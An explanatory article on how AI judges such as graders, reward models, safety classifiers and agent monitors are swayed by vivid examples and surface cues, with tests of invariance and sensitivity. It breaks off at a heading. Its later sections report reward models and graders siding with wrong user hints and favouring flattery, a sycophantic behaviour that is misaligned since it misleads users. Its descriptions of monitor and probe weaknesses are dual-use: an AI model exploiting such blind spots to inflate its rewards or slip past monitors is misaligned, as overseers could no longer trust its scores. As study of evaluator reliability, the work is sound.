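# How vivid examples and surface cues mislead AI judges of arguments and reports

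## What does it mean for an AI judge to react to an example instead of the claim?

An AI judge is an AI model that gives a verdict on a text. Most AI judges today are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, or smaller models built from them. Companies and researchers use them to grade answers, review papers, moderate social media posts and monitor other AI systems, mainly because there is far more text than people can read. A judge assessing how well an essay argues should respond to the argument. But the essay's anecdotes, quotations, tone, length and, if it is given, author's name can also push the verdict up or down. Vocabulary can mislead a judge too, because an article that condemns a massacre uses many of the same words as one that celebrates it.

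### The kinds of AI judge

The easiest kind of AI judge to set up is the prompted grader, also called an "autograder" or "LLM-as-a-judge", which is a general-purpose language model given written instructions. According to *JudgeStealer* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), these typically contain the user's question, one or more answers, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer. The grader scores a single answer, chooses between two, or ranks several, with or without a written explanation. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instructs the model to explain its reasoning and then rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), comparisons are central to collecting preferences, while single scores matter most where a grade has to be meaningful on its own, as in feedback to students. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*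 (2026) notes that these graders also label and filter training data for other models.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a hypothetical researcher who grades answers by hand and then passes the work to a prompted grader. One question is where statisticians chose to reinforce aircraft during the Second World War. An answer that says only "the areas with the least bullet holes" earns about 3 out of 10. An answer worth 9 or 10 also explains that aircraft hit there often did not return to be counted. Both answers name the same areas, so the grader has to respond to the reasoning to tell them apart.

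Developers train a reward model on examples of preferred and rejected answers instead of giving it written criteria. The trained model takes a question and an answer and returns one number. Sun and colleagues note that it usually gives no explanation, and its standards are whatever it learned from the training data. Developers mostly use reward models to train other models, which learn to produce answers that score highly.

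A safety classifier decides whether a text falls under a prohibited category. For classifiers that guard a chatbot, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) separates deciding whether the user's request is unsafe from deciding whether the reply is unsafe given that request. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) documents a free model that outside developers can use. The model takes text and images and returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each of thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence.

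The categories need not be fixed in advance. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a classifier that takes a text together with a yes/no question about it, for instance whether the text promotes violence. The model computes a raw score for the word "yes" and another for the word "no", and turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

score = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no))

Equal raw scores for "yes" and "no" give 0.5, which is the threshold for a "yes". If "yes" leads by 2, the result is about 0.88. In one training example, a user asks how to make a weapon at home and the assistant declines to help. The question is whether the response promotes physical violence, and the correct label is "no", even though the request mentions a weapon.

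OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews an AI agent's actions, its conversation with the user and its chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers. The monitor looks for signs that the agent has gone beyond its instructions, such as moving sensitive data without authorization, and can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) supports including the chain of thought, reporting that reading it can catch far more misbehaviour than reading actions and outputs alone.

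Some monitors are probes, small classifiers that developers train on a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes text) instead of on text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces probes to a diagnostic technique for finding what information a model represents and where. Probes have since become attractive as monitors because they reuse computation the model has already done. In OpenAI's system, a suspicious pattern of activations pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful.

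AI judges are also trained on data that other AI models have labelled or filtered. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) trained its probe on labels from an LLM-based judge and excluded unlabelled text from both training and evaluation. *Shieldstral* used a language model to check the labels in public safety datasets and dropped every sample where the model disagreed with the label. This probably removed many labelling mistakes, but it could also have removed correctly labelled texts that the language model misread. Those may be the same texts in which harmless content looks harmful.

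### Claims, examples and surface cues

A text's claim is what it asserts or argues for. Writers support and illustrate claims with other material, including salient example content, which is a vivid case, quotation or detail that draws attention but isn't the claim itself. An example is still part of what the writer is saying, and it may bear on whether the claim is true.

A surface cue is a feature, such as a word, topic, tone, length or label, that can change without changing the correct verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached short labels to answers without changing the answers. The labels gave, for instance, the supposed year of an answer (1950 or 2025), or its author's gender or education. On their account, a faithful judge bases its verdict on the quality of the content, regardless of the label. Dubois and colleagues list other cues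 that earlier studies had linked to higher scores, including greater length, certain keywords and having been written by the same model that does the grading.

Whether a feature counts as a surface cue depends on the question. Length is irrelevant to whether an answer is correct, but it determines whether a summary keeps to 200 words. A judge therefore makes this error when something irrelevant to its question changes its verdict, whether that is an example, a cue or a quotation.

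### Use and mention

Quotation is especially relevant here because philosophers have long distinguished using a word from mentioning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) illustrates the distinction with two sentences. The writer uses the name to talk about a man in "Jim went to Paris", but mentions it to talk about the name itself in "'Jim' has three letters". People who report, study or argue against harmful language have to mention it all the time.

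Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, applied the use-mention distinction to AI classifiers. They studied counterspeech, which is posts that answer hateful or misleading ones. For example, a reply that says it is inaccurate to call a vaccine "an experimental gene therapy" repeats the misleading phrase to reject it. Across 1,826 pairs of posts and replies, the longest run of text shared by a post and its reply averaged 3.44 words. A classifier may therefore be unable to tell the post from the reply by the words alone.

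Quotation marks would help a classifier tell whether a writer is using words or only mentioning them, but people often leave them out online. Even when they appear, they don't settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a writer can use and mention the same words at once, as newspapers do when they work a few quoted words into their own sentences, and that philosophers still dispute exactly where to draw the line. A classifier that ignored everything inside quotation marks would miss part of what many sentences assert.

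A judge that confuses use with mention can flag a harmless or acceptable text (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it misses. Gligorić and colleagues treat the false positive rate for counterspeech as a rate of censorship.

Even a low false positive rate can mean that most flags are wrong. Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10%. The classifier flags 90 of the harmful posts and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about 85% of the flagged posts are harmless. Graders and reward models return scores instead of flags, so their corresponding mistakes are scores that are too high or too low.

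### An invented example: the shark column

Suppose a newspaper columnist argues that sharks are less dangerous than people believe. (The column and the verdicts below are invented.) The column opens with a graphic account of a fatal attack, including the bite, the blood in the water and friends dragging the swimmer onto the sand. The columnist then compares the number of fatal shark attacks on that coast with the number of people who swim there and the number who drown, and concludes that the fear is out of proportion. This conclusion is the claim, and the attack is salient example content. The columnist describes the attack without quoting anyone, so the column poses no problem of use and mention.

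The newspaper first runs the column through a violence filter. If the filter uses OpenAI's definition of violence, which covers content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", it should flag the column, because the column depicts a death. Passing it because of its reassuring conclusion would be a false negative. If the filter is instead meant to catch text that promotes violence, it should pass the column, and flagging it because of the blood would be a false positive.

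Operators can easily confuse what a text depicts with what its writer is doing, since the same list includes categories of both types. OpenAI defines hate as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes" it, whereas content only has to depict violence to fall under the violence category. A newspaper that deleted every column with a violence flag would lose the shark column, even though the filter had correctly flagged a depiction of violence. The mistake would be the newspaper's, for choosing a filter that doesn't test for what the newspaper cares about.

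A topic labeller has to file each column under one main subject: wildlife, crime, accidents or health. This column belongs under wildlife because it is about sharks and the risk they pose. A labeller that chose accidents would have based its label on the opening. If the newspaper wanted every subject that a column touches on, accidents would be a reasonable second label.

OpenAI scans conversations with its GPT-6 Astra model in two stages. A fast classifier first checks whether the content relates to cybersecurity or to biological and chemical risks, and a slower "safety reasoner" then checks whether a response falls into a threat category. A harmless lecture on viruses could rightly trigger the first stage. This would be a false positive only if the second stage, or a person reading the logs, treated the topic as evidence of harm.

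The last judge is an argument grader, which scores how well the columnist's reasons support the conclusion. The correct score depends on whether the figures in the comparison with swimmers and drownings are accurate and cover the same years, and whether a death rate is the right measure of danger. One death is compatible with a very low risk, so the opening should have little effect on the score. A grader could wrongly treat the death as refuting the conclusion, or mistake the column for a warning about sharks. It could also give the column a higher score than the figures justify because the first paragraph is gripping.

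### When an example should change the verdict

A judge is often right to react to an example. If the columnist had claimed that sharks never kill people, the opening would refute the claim by itself. If the only support for the actual claim were a friend who swims every morning and has never met a shark, the grader should mark the column down, because one swimmer's experience is almost no evidence of how common attacks are. A grader of factual accuracy should treat it as a serious fault if the columnist made up the attack.

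Some content is also harmful regardless of who says it or why. OpenAI's "illicit" category covers advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts. A journalist who reprints a working recipe for a poison to denounce it has still given readers the recipe. Someone who wants to spread a slur can likewise attribute it to someone else. The setting also matters. *Shieldstral* observes that content suitable for a cybersecurity research tool could do serious harm on a mental health support platform, so it lets each operator write the question.

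Whether a cue is relevant is sometimes debatable. Marioriyad and colleagues count the year on an answer as irrelevant, and for a short story it surely is. But for a factual question that the grader cannot check, a date of 1950 might be a sensible reason to doubt the answer, as it would be for a human reader.

A single verdict seldom shows what caused it. If the columnist's figures are poor, a grader that marked the column down for its gore and one that checked the figures may both give it a 3. To tell them apart, someone has to edit the column and run the graders again. One edit could replace the graphic opening with a plain statement that a shark killed a swimmer at that beach. The original and edited columns are then a minimal pair, two texts that differ in one controlled respect. A good argument grader keeps its score after this edit (invariance) and changes it when a different edit removes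 the comparison with drownings (sensitivity). A good filter for graphic violence changes its score after the first edit but not the second.

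## How can we test whether a judge is reading the claim?

Invariance and sensitivity need separate tests, because a grader can have either one without the other.

### Minimal pairs and the two conditions

A minimal pair is useful only if the tester knows whether the correct verdict differs between the two texts. The size of the edit doesn't determine this. Changing "few sharks attack people" to "no sharks attack people" alters one word and makes the claim false, while rewriting the whole opening paragraph can leave the argument unchanged. The correct verdict also depends on what the judge is asked to grade. Making the column more formal should affect its grade for tone but not for argument.

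Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, set out two conditions for a valid judge. It must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the correct verdict alone, and it must change its verdict when an edit changes the correct one. They adapted these conditions from a checklist that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020 for testing language models, and expressed each as a probability:

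S = P(J(Tx) = J(x)), for edits T that leave the correct verdict alone

R = P(J(Tx) ≠ J(x)), for edits T that change the correct verdict

Here x is a text, Tx is the same text after an edit, and J is the judge's verdict. S measures invariance and R measures sensitivity.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the newspaper tests its argument grader with 40 edits to the shark column. Twenty are harmless, such as reordering clauses, adding a subheading or toning down the gory details. The grader keeps its verdict on 18 of them, so S = 18/20 = 0.90. The other 20 change how well the column supports its claim. One deletes the drowning figures, and another turns "less dangerous than people believe" into "not dangerous at all". The grader changes its verdict on only 6 of these, so R = 6/20 = 0.30. A tester who tried only the harmless edits would have thought the grader was sound. Twenty edits of each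 kind is a small sample, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 0.70 to 0.97 for S and 0.15 to 0.52 for R.

Chen and colleagues report both S and R because neither means much alone. A grader that gives every column 5 out of 10 never changes its verdict, so it scores S = 1 and R = 0 without reading anything, while a grader that changes its verdict after every edit scores S = 0 and R = 1. Both average 0.5, even though they fail in opposite ways. A harmonic mean would give both graders 0, but it wouldn't show whether a mediocre grader's problem is low S or low R.

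High scores on both still don't guarantee correct verdicts. A judge that called every good argument bad and every bad one good would score 1 on both, because it would keep or change its verdict whenever it should. So the tester also has to check some verdicts against the right answers.

If the judge gives scores, someone has to decide when a change in score counts as a new verdict. If the column's score drops from 7 to 6, the verdict changes under a pass mark of 7 but not under a pass mark of 5. Chen and colleagues asked each judge for a grade, tried a range of cut-offs, and compared the judges at cut-offs where S was at least 0.90.

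### Edits to a claim's scope and strength

Chen and colleagues applied this method to the question of whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They made two kinds of edit that should change the answer. Scope edits widen the set of cases a claim covers, for instance by turning "some" into "all" or by restating one observation as a general fact. Strength edits make a claim more certain about the same cases, by deleting "may", adding "substantially" or dropping the conditions under which researchers saw the effect. If the shark columnist had data from one coast, extending the conclusion to every coast would be a scope edit, and changing "the figures suggest" to "the figures prove" would be a strength edit.

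An AI model from one family wrote the edits, and a model from a second family checked that the facts had stayed the same. Three people, who did not know which sentence was the original, decided which one, if either, claimed more than the evidence allowed. If an AI model had made this decision, the experiment would have shown only whether models agree with each other. Pairs of annotators agreed on an average of 85% of the 478 items. The researchers kept 246 edits to claims and 96 harmless edits, and gave them to seven judges from other model families.

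On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits to claims.

| Judge | S | R | R for scope edits | R for strength edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
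| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

Even the most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed more than two in five of the edits to claims. Llama 4 Scout missed nine in ten, so its excellent S is almost no evidence of whether it was reading the claims.

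The judges noticed scope edits more often than strength edits, by 12.1 percentage points on average. All seven judges showed this gap, although Llama 4 Scout's was only 0.3 points. Length doesn't seem to explain the gap, since both kinds of edit changed sentence length by about 5%, and a gap of 7.3 points remained among edits that shortened the sentence. But the judges noticed one kind of strength edit, deleting a condition, more often (37.9%) than one kind of scope edit, widening the population (29.9%). They noticed the deletion of a hedge such as "may" least often (21.0%).

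The study covers four domains, but Chen and colleagues pool the results, so the pattern may not hold in each one. Most of the judges were small or cheap models, and stronger models may detect more. Chen and colleagues also report in the abstract that pressure to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but they had not yet run that experiment.

The main limit for anyone interested in examples is that the average S of 0.945 includes no test of vivid detail or of extra length, a well-known cue for reward models. The researchers planned five types of harmless edit but dropped the two that added words to a sentence, because the annotators could not agree that these were harmless. When an edit added a short description of something the sentence already named, agreement fell to 40%. In a follow-up batch, one of the three annotators usually thought that such a description changed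 what the sentence claimed, and the other two almost never did. The three remaining types changed format, register and clause order.

### Other tests of invariance and sensitivity

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) measured something close to both quantities in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, two years before Chen and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured sensitivity in AI judges. Doddapaneni's team put errors into answers by GPT-4 Turbo, for example by changing 1987 to 1887 or "electricity" to "magnetism", and checked whether AI graders lowered their scores. They also made 516 edits that should not have changed the score, including paraphrases. On average, the graders missed more than half of the errors. Sometimes a grader described the error in its explanation but did not change the score.

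Their results also show that S and R can trade off. When GPT-4 Turbo graded single answers and explained its scores, it kept its score on 71% of the harmless edits and changed it on 46% of the factual errors. With a scoring rubric, it kept its score on 96% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 27% of the factual errors. The rubric only allowed scores from 1 to 3, which may be part of the reason, although widening the scale to 5 helped only slightly. Measuring steadiness alone would have made the rubric look like an improvement.

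A judge can also make the opposite mistake and mark down answers for harmless changes. Doddapaneni and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B a correct answer to compare with each answer it graded. It gave full marks to at most 5% of the answers containing errors, but also to only 13% of the harmlessly edited answers, so it was mostly being harsh rather than detecting errors.

AI graders do detect larger changes. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a system that scores written answers for skills such as collaboration, by pairing questions with answers written for other questions. The average score fell from 3.11 to 2.38 when the new question tested the same skill, and to 1.69 when it tested a different one. A grader can therefore be good at detecting answers to the wrong question but still miss a one-word change to a claim.

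Judges sometimes change their verdicts after edits that should make no difference. *reWordBench* (2025) tested reward models by making such edits to their inputs. Some leading models reversed their preference after a change of a few words, and accuracy sometimes fell well below chance.

### Bias and noise

A changed verdict may be noise, because many judges give different verdicts when run twice on the same text. Suppose the newspaper reruns its grader on the unedited column 20 times, and the verdict changes in 2 of those runs. An S of 0.90 would then be no evidence that the harmless edits had any effect.

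*JudgeSense* (2026) compares how consistently a judge answers when the request is reworded with how consistently it answers when the same request is repeated. Across 25 judges, rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on a task with ordered scores and by no more than 0.057 on the others.

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 reproduced its own grade on only 41% of repeats, so noise is a concern. But its verdict changed on just 8% of the harmless edits, so noise probably explains little of the 56% of claim edits it detected.

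Consistency doesn't show that a judge is reading the claim, because a judge that always prefers the first answer will make the same choice whenever it sees the same pair in the same order. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 judges and 541,000 judgments, found that highly consistent judges often had a severe bias of this kind.

Some statistics that look like measures of a judge mostly describe the test. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu then calculated KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently the items on a test rank whatever the test is scoring. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for verdicts with no errors. A perfect judge would have scored about the same, so the first figure doesn't show that the judge was mediocre.

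Zhu built the answers and knew the correct verdicts, and so could measure the judge's accuracy. The judge accepted 10.4% of the points an answer did not make and rejected 0.1% of the points the answer did make. Zhu had replaced many of the missing points with a sentence on the same topic that made a different claim, so the judge could usually tell a claim from one that looked similar. This was probably easier than assessing an essay, because the checklist told the judge which claims to look for.

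### Test sets that leak

Researchers often validate a judge by checking how often it agrees with existing labels, such as which of two answers people preferred. This is good evidence only if a judge has to understand the answers to match the labels.

Chen and colleagues tested this by training simple predictors on surface features, including length, punctuation and short strings of characters. The predictors had to pick which of two answers the label favoured, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They matched 54.7% of the labels in RM-Bench, 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. This range of 55% to 67% comes from four public test sets, although Chen and colleagues say it covers five. The fifth, HelpSteer2, rates answers one at a time and has no comparable figure. The strings of characters also capture some vocabulary, so the predictors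 had some information about content.

Surface cues can give away the preferred answer in RewardBench, even though its designers tried to stop judges from gaining by preferring long answers. According to Chen and colleagues, the preferred answer is the longer one in only 40.3% of its pairs, so a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that, in the same test set, the preferred answers to maths questions put the result in a box, while the rejected ones put it under a heading. A judge could therefore learn to pick the boxed answer without doing any maths.

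Other researchers have found similar leaks in some datasets but not others. *Style over Substance* (2026) examined preferences between descriptions of people's emotions. A predictor that saw neither the descriptions nor the recordings matched 65.5% of the labels. *UNMASK* (2026) found signals from length and formatting in parts of RewardBench 2, but none of its 95 candidate features was significant in the part on following precise instructions. In the figures from Chen and colleagues, RM-Bench comes closest to chance. They credit its design, which deliberately presents answers at three levels of style.

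A judge that agrees with 67% of the votes in MT-Bench may have understood the answers, or it may have relied on their length and formatting. Chen and colleagues suggest calculating how much room a test set leaves for a judge to show that it understands. They measure how well people and surface predictors each agree with the labels, correct both scores for chance, and subtract the predictors' score from people's. If the corrected scores were 0.60 for people and 0.35 for the predictors, the test set would leave a judge only 0.25 of room.

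The correction for chance can be large. With two equally common labels, a judge that agrees 80% of the time has a corrected score of (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. In *Reliability without Validity*, raw agreement exceeded corrected agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points for every judge.

Labels can be correct even when a surface feature such as length predicts them. People may prefer longer answers because those answers are often more complete, in which case length predicts the right verdict without being the reason for it. A judge that agrees with the labels far more often than any surface predictor does must be using something else, but agreement close to the predictors' level proves little about whether the judge is reading the claim.

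### A statistical model of grader bias

Testers often have a pile of existing scores and no minimal pairs. Dubois and colleagues offer a regression model that separates several influences on those scores. Its simplest useful form is:

hidden score = b0 + b1 × grader + b2 × model

Here "grader" is +1 for an AI grader and −1 for a human, and "model" is +1 if model A wrote the answer and −1 if model B did. Cut-points divide the hidden scale into grades from 1 to 10. The gap between the AI and human graders is 2 × b1, so if b1 is −0.5, the AI grader is harsher by one unit on the hidden scale, whichever model wrote the answer. The same analysis also estimates whether model A is better than model B.

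Researchers can then add terms to the statistical model for the biases they suspect. A term for each combination of grader and AI model shows whether a grader favours answers from its own model family, and a term for each question shows which questions get low scores from every grader. When graders choose between two answers, researchers can include the difference in length, with a separate slope for each grader. If an AI grader's slope were 0.4 for every 100 extra tokens (chunks of text), an answer 100 tokens longer than an equally good rival would win about 60% of the time instead of 50%.

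The model can also show whether graders disagree because of noise or because of a consistent difference between them. In one simulated example from Dubois and colleagues, subtracting each grader's average harshness removes most of a large apparent disagreement between human and AI graders, which suggests that they differed mainly in how generously they scored.

The newspaper could add a term to its model for whether a column opens with a graphic example, with separate slopes for human and AI graders. But if columnists with weak figures also use graphic examples more often, those columns might score low only because of the figures. The model can adjust for the quality of the figures only if someone has measured it. Dubois and colleagues explain their method using only simulated data, so their results aren't evidence that real graders have these biases.

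### Which evidence is most direct?

Swapping the example while keeping the claim fixed, as in the edit to the shark column's opening, comes closest to showing whether a judge reacts to the example instead of the claim. Both versions have to support the claim equally well, because a grader should mark a column down for replacing national statistics with an anecdote. Few researchers have run experiments like this.

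Inserting an irrelevant detail is a little less direct as a test. It can show that a judge is easily distracted, but it also makes the text longer. The added detail may also change what the text claims, as the annotators' disagreement in the study by Chen and colleagues suggests. And a grader of writing might be right to penalise a digression.

Marioriyad and colleagues attached labels giving dates and authors' education without changing the text. This is a cleaner experiment than inserting a detail, but we learn less from it about examples, because a label isn't part of the argument. A judge that defers to an author's degree might not be swayed by a gory opening.

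Correlation alone is the weakest evidence, because features of a text tend to occur together. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) found that scores varied with the length of a paper's title and the density of its formulas. The AI reviewer may have been reacting to either feature, or to something else common in such papers.

The same caution applies to much larger studies. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 judges to compare 50,013 pairs of answers overall and on 87 attributes, then calculated how much weight each attribute had in predicting each judge's overall choices. For Gemma 3 27B, empathy had a larger weight than correctness. The model may reward empathy over correctness, but *JudgeProfile* notes that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation. Empathetic answers might also have been better in some way that the attributes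 missed.

*RATE* (2024) compared simple correlations with estimates from controlled rewrites, in which a language model changes one attribute of an answer and tries to leave the rest alone. The two methods gave substantially different results across a range of reward models and attributes. Rewriting introduces its own errors, because the language model may also fix typos. *RATE* therefore rewrites each text twice, first changing the attribute and then changing it back, and compares the two rewrites. To test the shark column this way, a tester would have a model tone down the opening and then make the result graphic again. The grader would score these two versions instead of the original, because both have been through the same clean-up.

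## Do reward models score quality or the features that accompany it?

A reward model's mistakes spread further than those of most AI judges, because developers train other models on its scores. If it gives extra credit for long answers, those models will learn to write long answers.

### Learning from pairs of answers

Developers start with questions that have two answers each, and ask people which answer is better. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, describe the usual next steps. The reward model gives the answers scores r1 and r2, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the scores into the probability that people prefer answer 1:

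P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

Only the difference between the scores matters, as with *Shieldstral*'s scores for "yes" and "no". If one response scores 1 point higher than another, the predicted chance that people prefer it is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The developers then train a language model on the reward model's scores, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from the original model.

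The training data record which answer people chose, but not why. Any feature that is more common in the chosen answers helps to predict the choices, so the reward model can learn to score answers higher for having it. Li and colleagues warn, for example, that if annotators choose longer answers because they are more informative, a reward model can learn to favour length even when the extra words add no information.

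The formula also determines how many points such a feature adds. If people compare pairs of equally good answers, one a list and the other a paragraph, and choose the list 60% of the time, the best-fitting scores put the list ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points.

Points for an accompanying feature can outweigh points for quality. For example, a reward model might give 1 point for correctness and 0.5 points for every hundred words. A correct answer of 100 words would score 1.5 and a wrong answer of 400 words would score 2.0, so the formula would give the correct answer only about a 38% chance of being preferred. The score does depend on correctness, and a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one of the same length, but 200 extra words are enough to offset the point lost for being wrong.

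In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) had a reward model called FsfairX score two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One was short and correct. The other had bold text and several paragraphs, and attributed the colours to an "autumn hormone" that doesn't exist. The wrong answer scored −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those scores give the wrong answer only a 50.4% chance of being preferred, but a system that keeps the higher-scoring answer would always choose the wrong one of these two.

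### Length, formatting and overlap with the question

One example could be a fluke, so Shinoda and colleagues also tested three reward models on RewardBench. For each cue, they compared a model's accuracy on pairs where the better answer had more of the cue with its accuracy on pairs where it had less. One cue was overlap, the share of an answer's words that also appear in the question.

| Cue | GRM (2 billion parameters): more / less | FsfairX (7 billion): more / less | INF-ORM (70 billion): more / less |
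|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 89.9% / 89.3% | 95.1% / 77.9% | 96.7% / 95.7% |
| Paragraphs | 92.8% / 90.7% | 93.2% / 75.6% | 97.8% / 93.9% |
| Exclamation marks | 94.3% / 85.6% | 90.8% / 71.1% | 97.9% / 90.7% |
| Overlap with the question | 92.2% / 89.9% | 79.5% / 82.5% | 97.4% / 95.7% |

FsfairX was 17 points less accurate when the better answer was the shorter one, while the accuracy of the other two models barely changed. Accuracy varied with exclamation marks for all three. The effects of overlap with the question's wording were small and went in both directions, so there's little sign here that such repetition misleads reward models. These comparisons are correlational, however, and the pairs in which the better answer is shorter may simply be harder.

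Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, using the double rewriting from *RATE* to make pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models scored the more structured answer higher 89.5% of the time and the longer answer higher 60.1% of the time.

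The high figure for structure is less concerning because people liked the lists too. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. Across the five features, the reward models tended to prefer responses with more of the feature (average correlation +0.36), while people slightly preferred responses with less (−0.12).

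Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair used list formatting, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these rates would correspond to bonuses of about 0.64 and 0.18 points if the answers did not otherwise differ. Annotators favored jargon only slightly, yet it was one of the features on which the reward models differed most from people, so the training data may be only part of the explanation.

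### Older and newer reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some have tried to remove it from their training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether the bias remained by comparing a 2023 reward model, built on the language model DeBERTa, with four newer ones. These included Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

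| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, padded correct answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Agrees with a wrong hint | Agrees with a right hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% | 95.9% |
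| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The length test used school maths problems, each with a wrong solution (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). Fein and colleagues measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one. DeBERTa was at chance when the solutions were of similar length, but right 84% of the time when the correct one was padded, so it was apparently rewarding little besides length.

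The newer models made the opposite mistake, and their accuracy fell when the correct solution was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. It is reasonable to score a correct solution slightly lower for padding, but it should still score above a wrong one. But on the more varied questions in RewardBench 2, the newer models' scores still tended to rise with length, though less than DeBERTa's did.

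To test hedging, Fein and colleagues began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A hedge changes what an answer claims, so it isn't a pure surface cue, and they defined an ideal order from best to worst: direct correct, hedged correct, hedged wrong, direct wrong. The reward models got much of this order wrong. Hedging the correct answer cut accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, and the newer models penalised it more than DeBERTa did. When both answers were wrong, the hedged one should have won, but it won most of the time in only one of 20 combinations of reward model and test set. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a similar finding that an otherwise identical answer scores higher if it states a higher numerical confidence.

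In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, AI judges rarely changed their verdicts when an edit deleted a hedge such as "may". The reward models did respond to the hedge in their test, perhaps because it was longer and came at the start. They penalized it whether or not the answer deserved confidence.

### Agreement with the user

To test for sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user even when the user is wrong, Fein and colleagues added a hint to each question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by one of the options. Following a hint can be reasonable when a judge can't identify the correct answer, so they kept only the questions for which a reward model scored the correct option highest without a hint. Any switch to a wrong option must therefore have come from the hint.

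All five models often switched. Skywork-Qwen-8B switched least often, on 23.7% of questions, and DeBERTa most often, on 63.3%. AllenAI-Llama-8B is recent and scores well elsewhere, but its choices still matched 58.3% of the wrong hints.

Adding any sentence to a question might change an unstable verdict, so the correct hints help to show whether agreement is the cause. AllenAI-Llama-8B kept the correct answer 99.6% of the time when the hint was correct, so the extra sentence alone did almost no harm. DeBERTa kept the correct answer only 60.2% of the time, even though it had answered all of these questions correctly without a hint. Some of its switches to wrong answers are probably due to instability rather than agreement.

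In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models chose flattering answers, which praised the user and endorsed the user's framing, about as often as people did. Three general-purpose models prompted to act as graders (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose them roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### Removing a bias from inside the model

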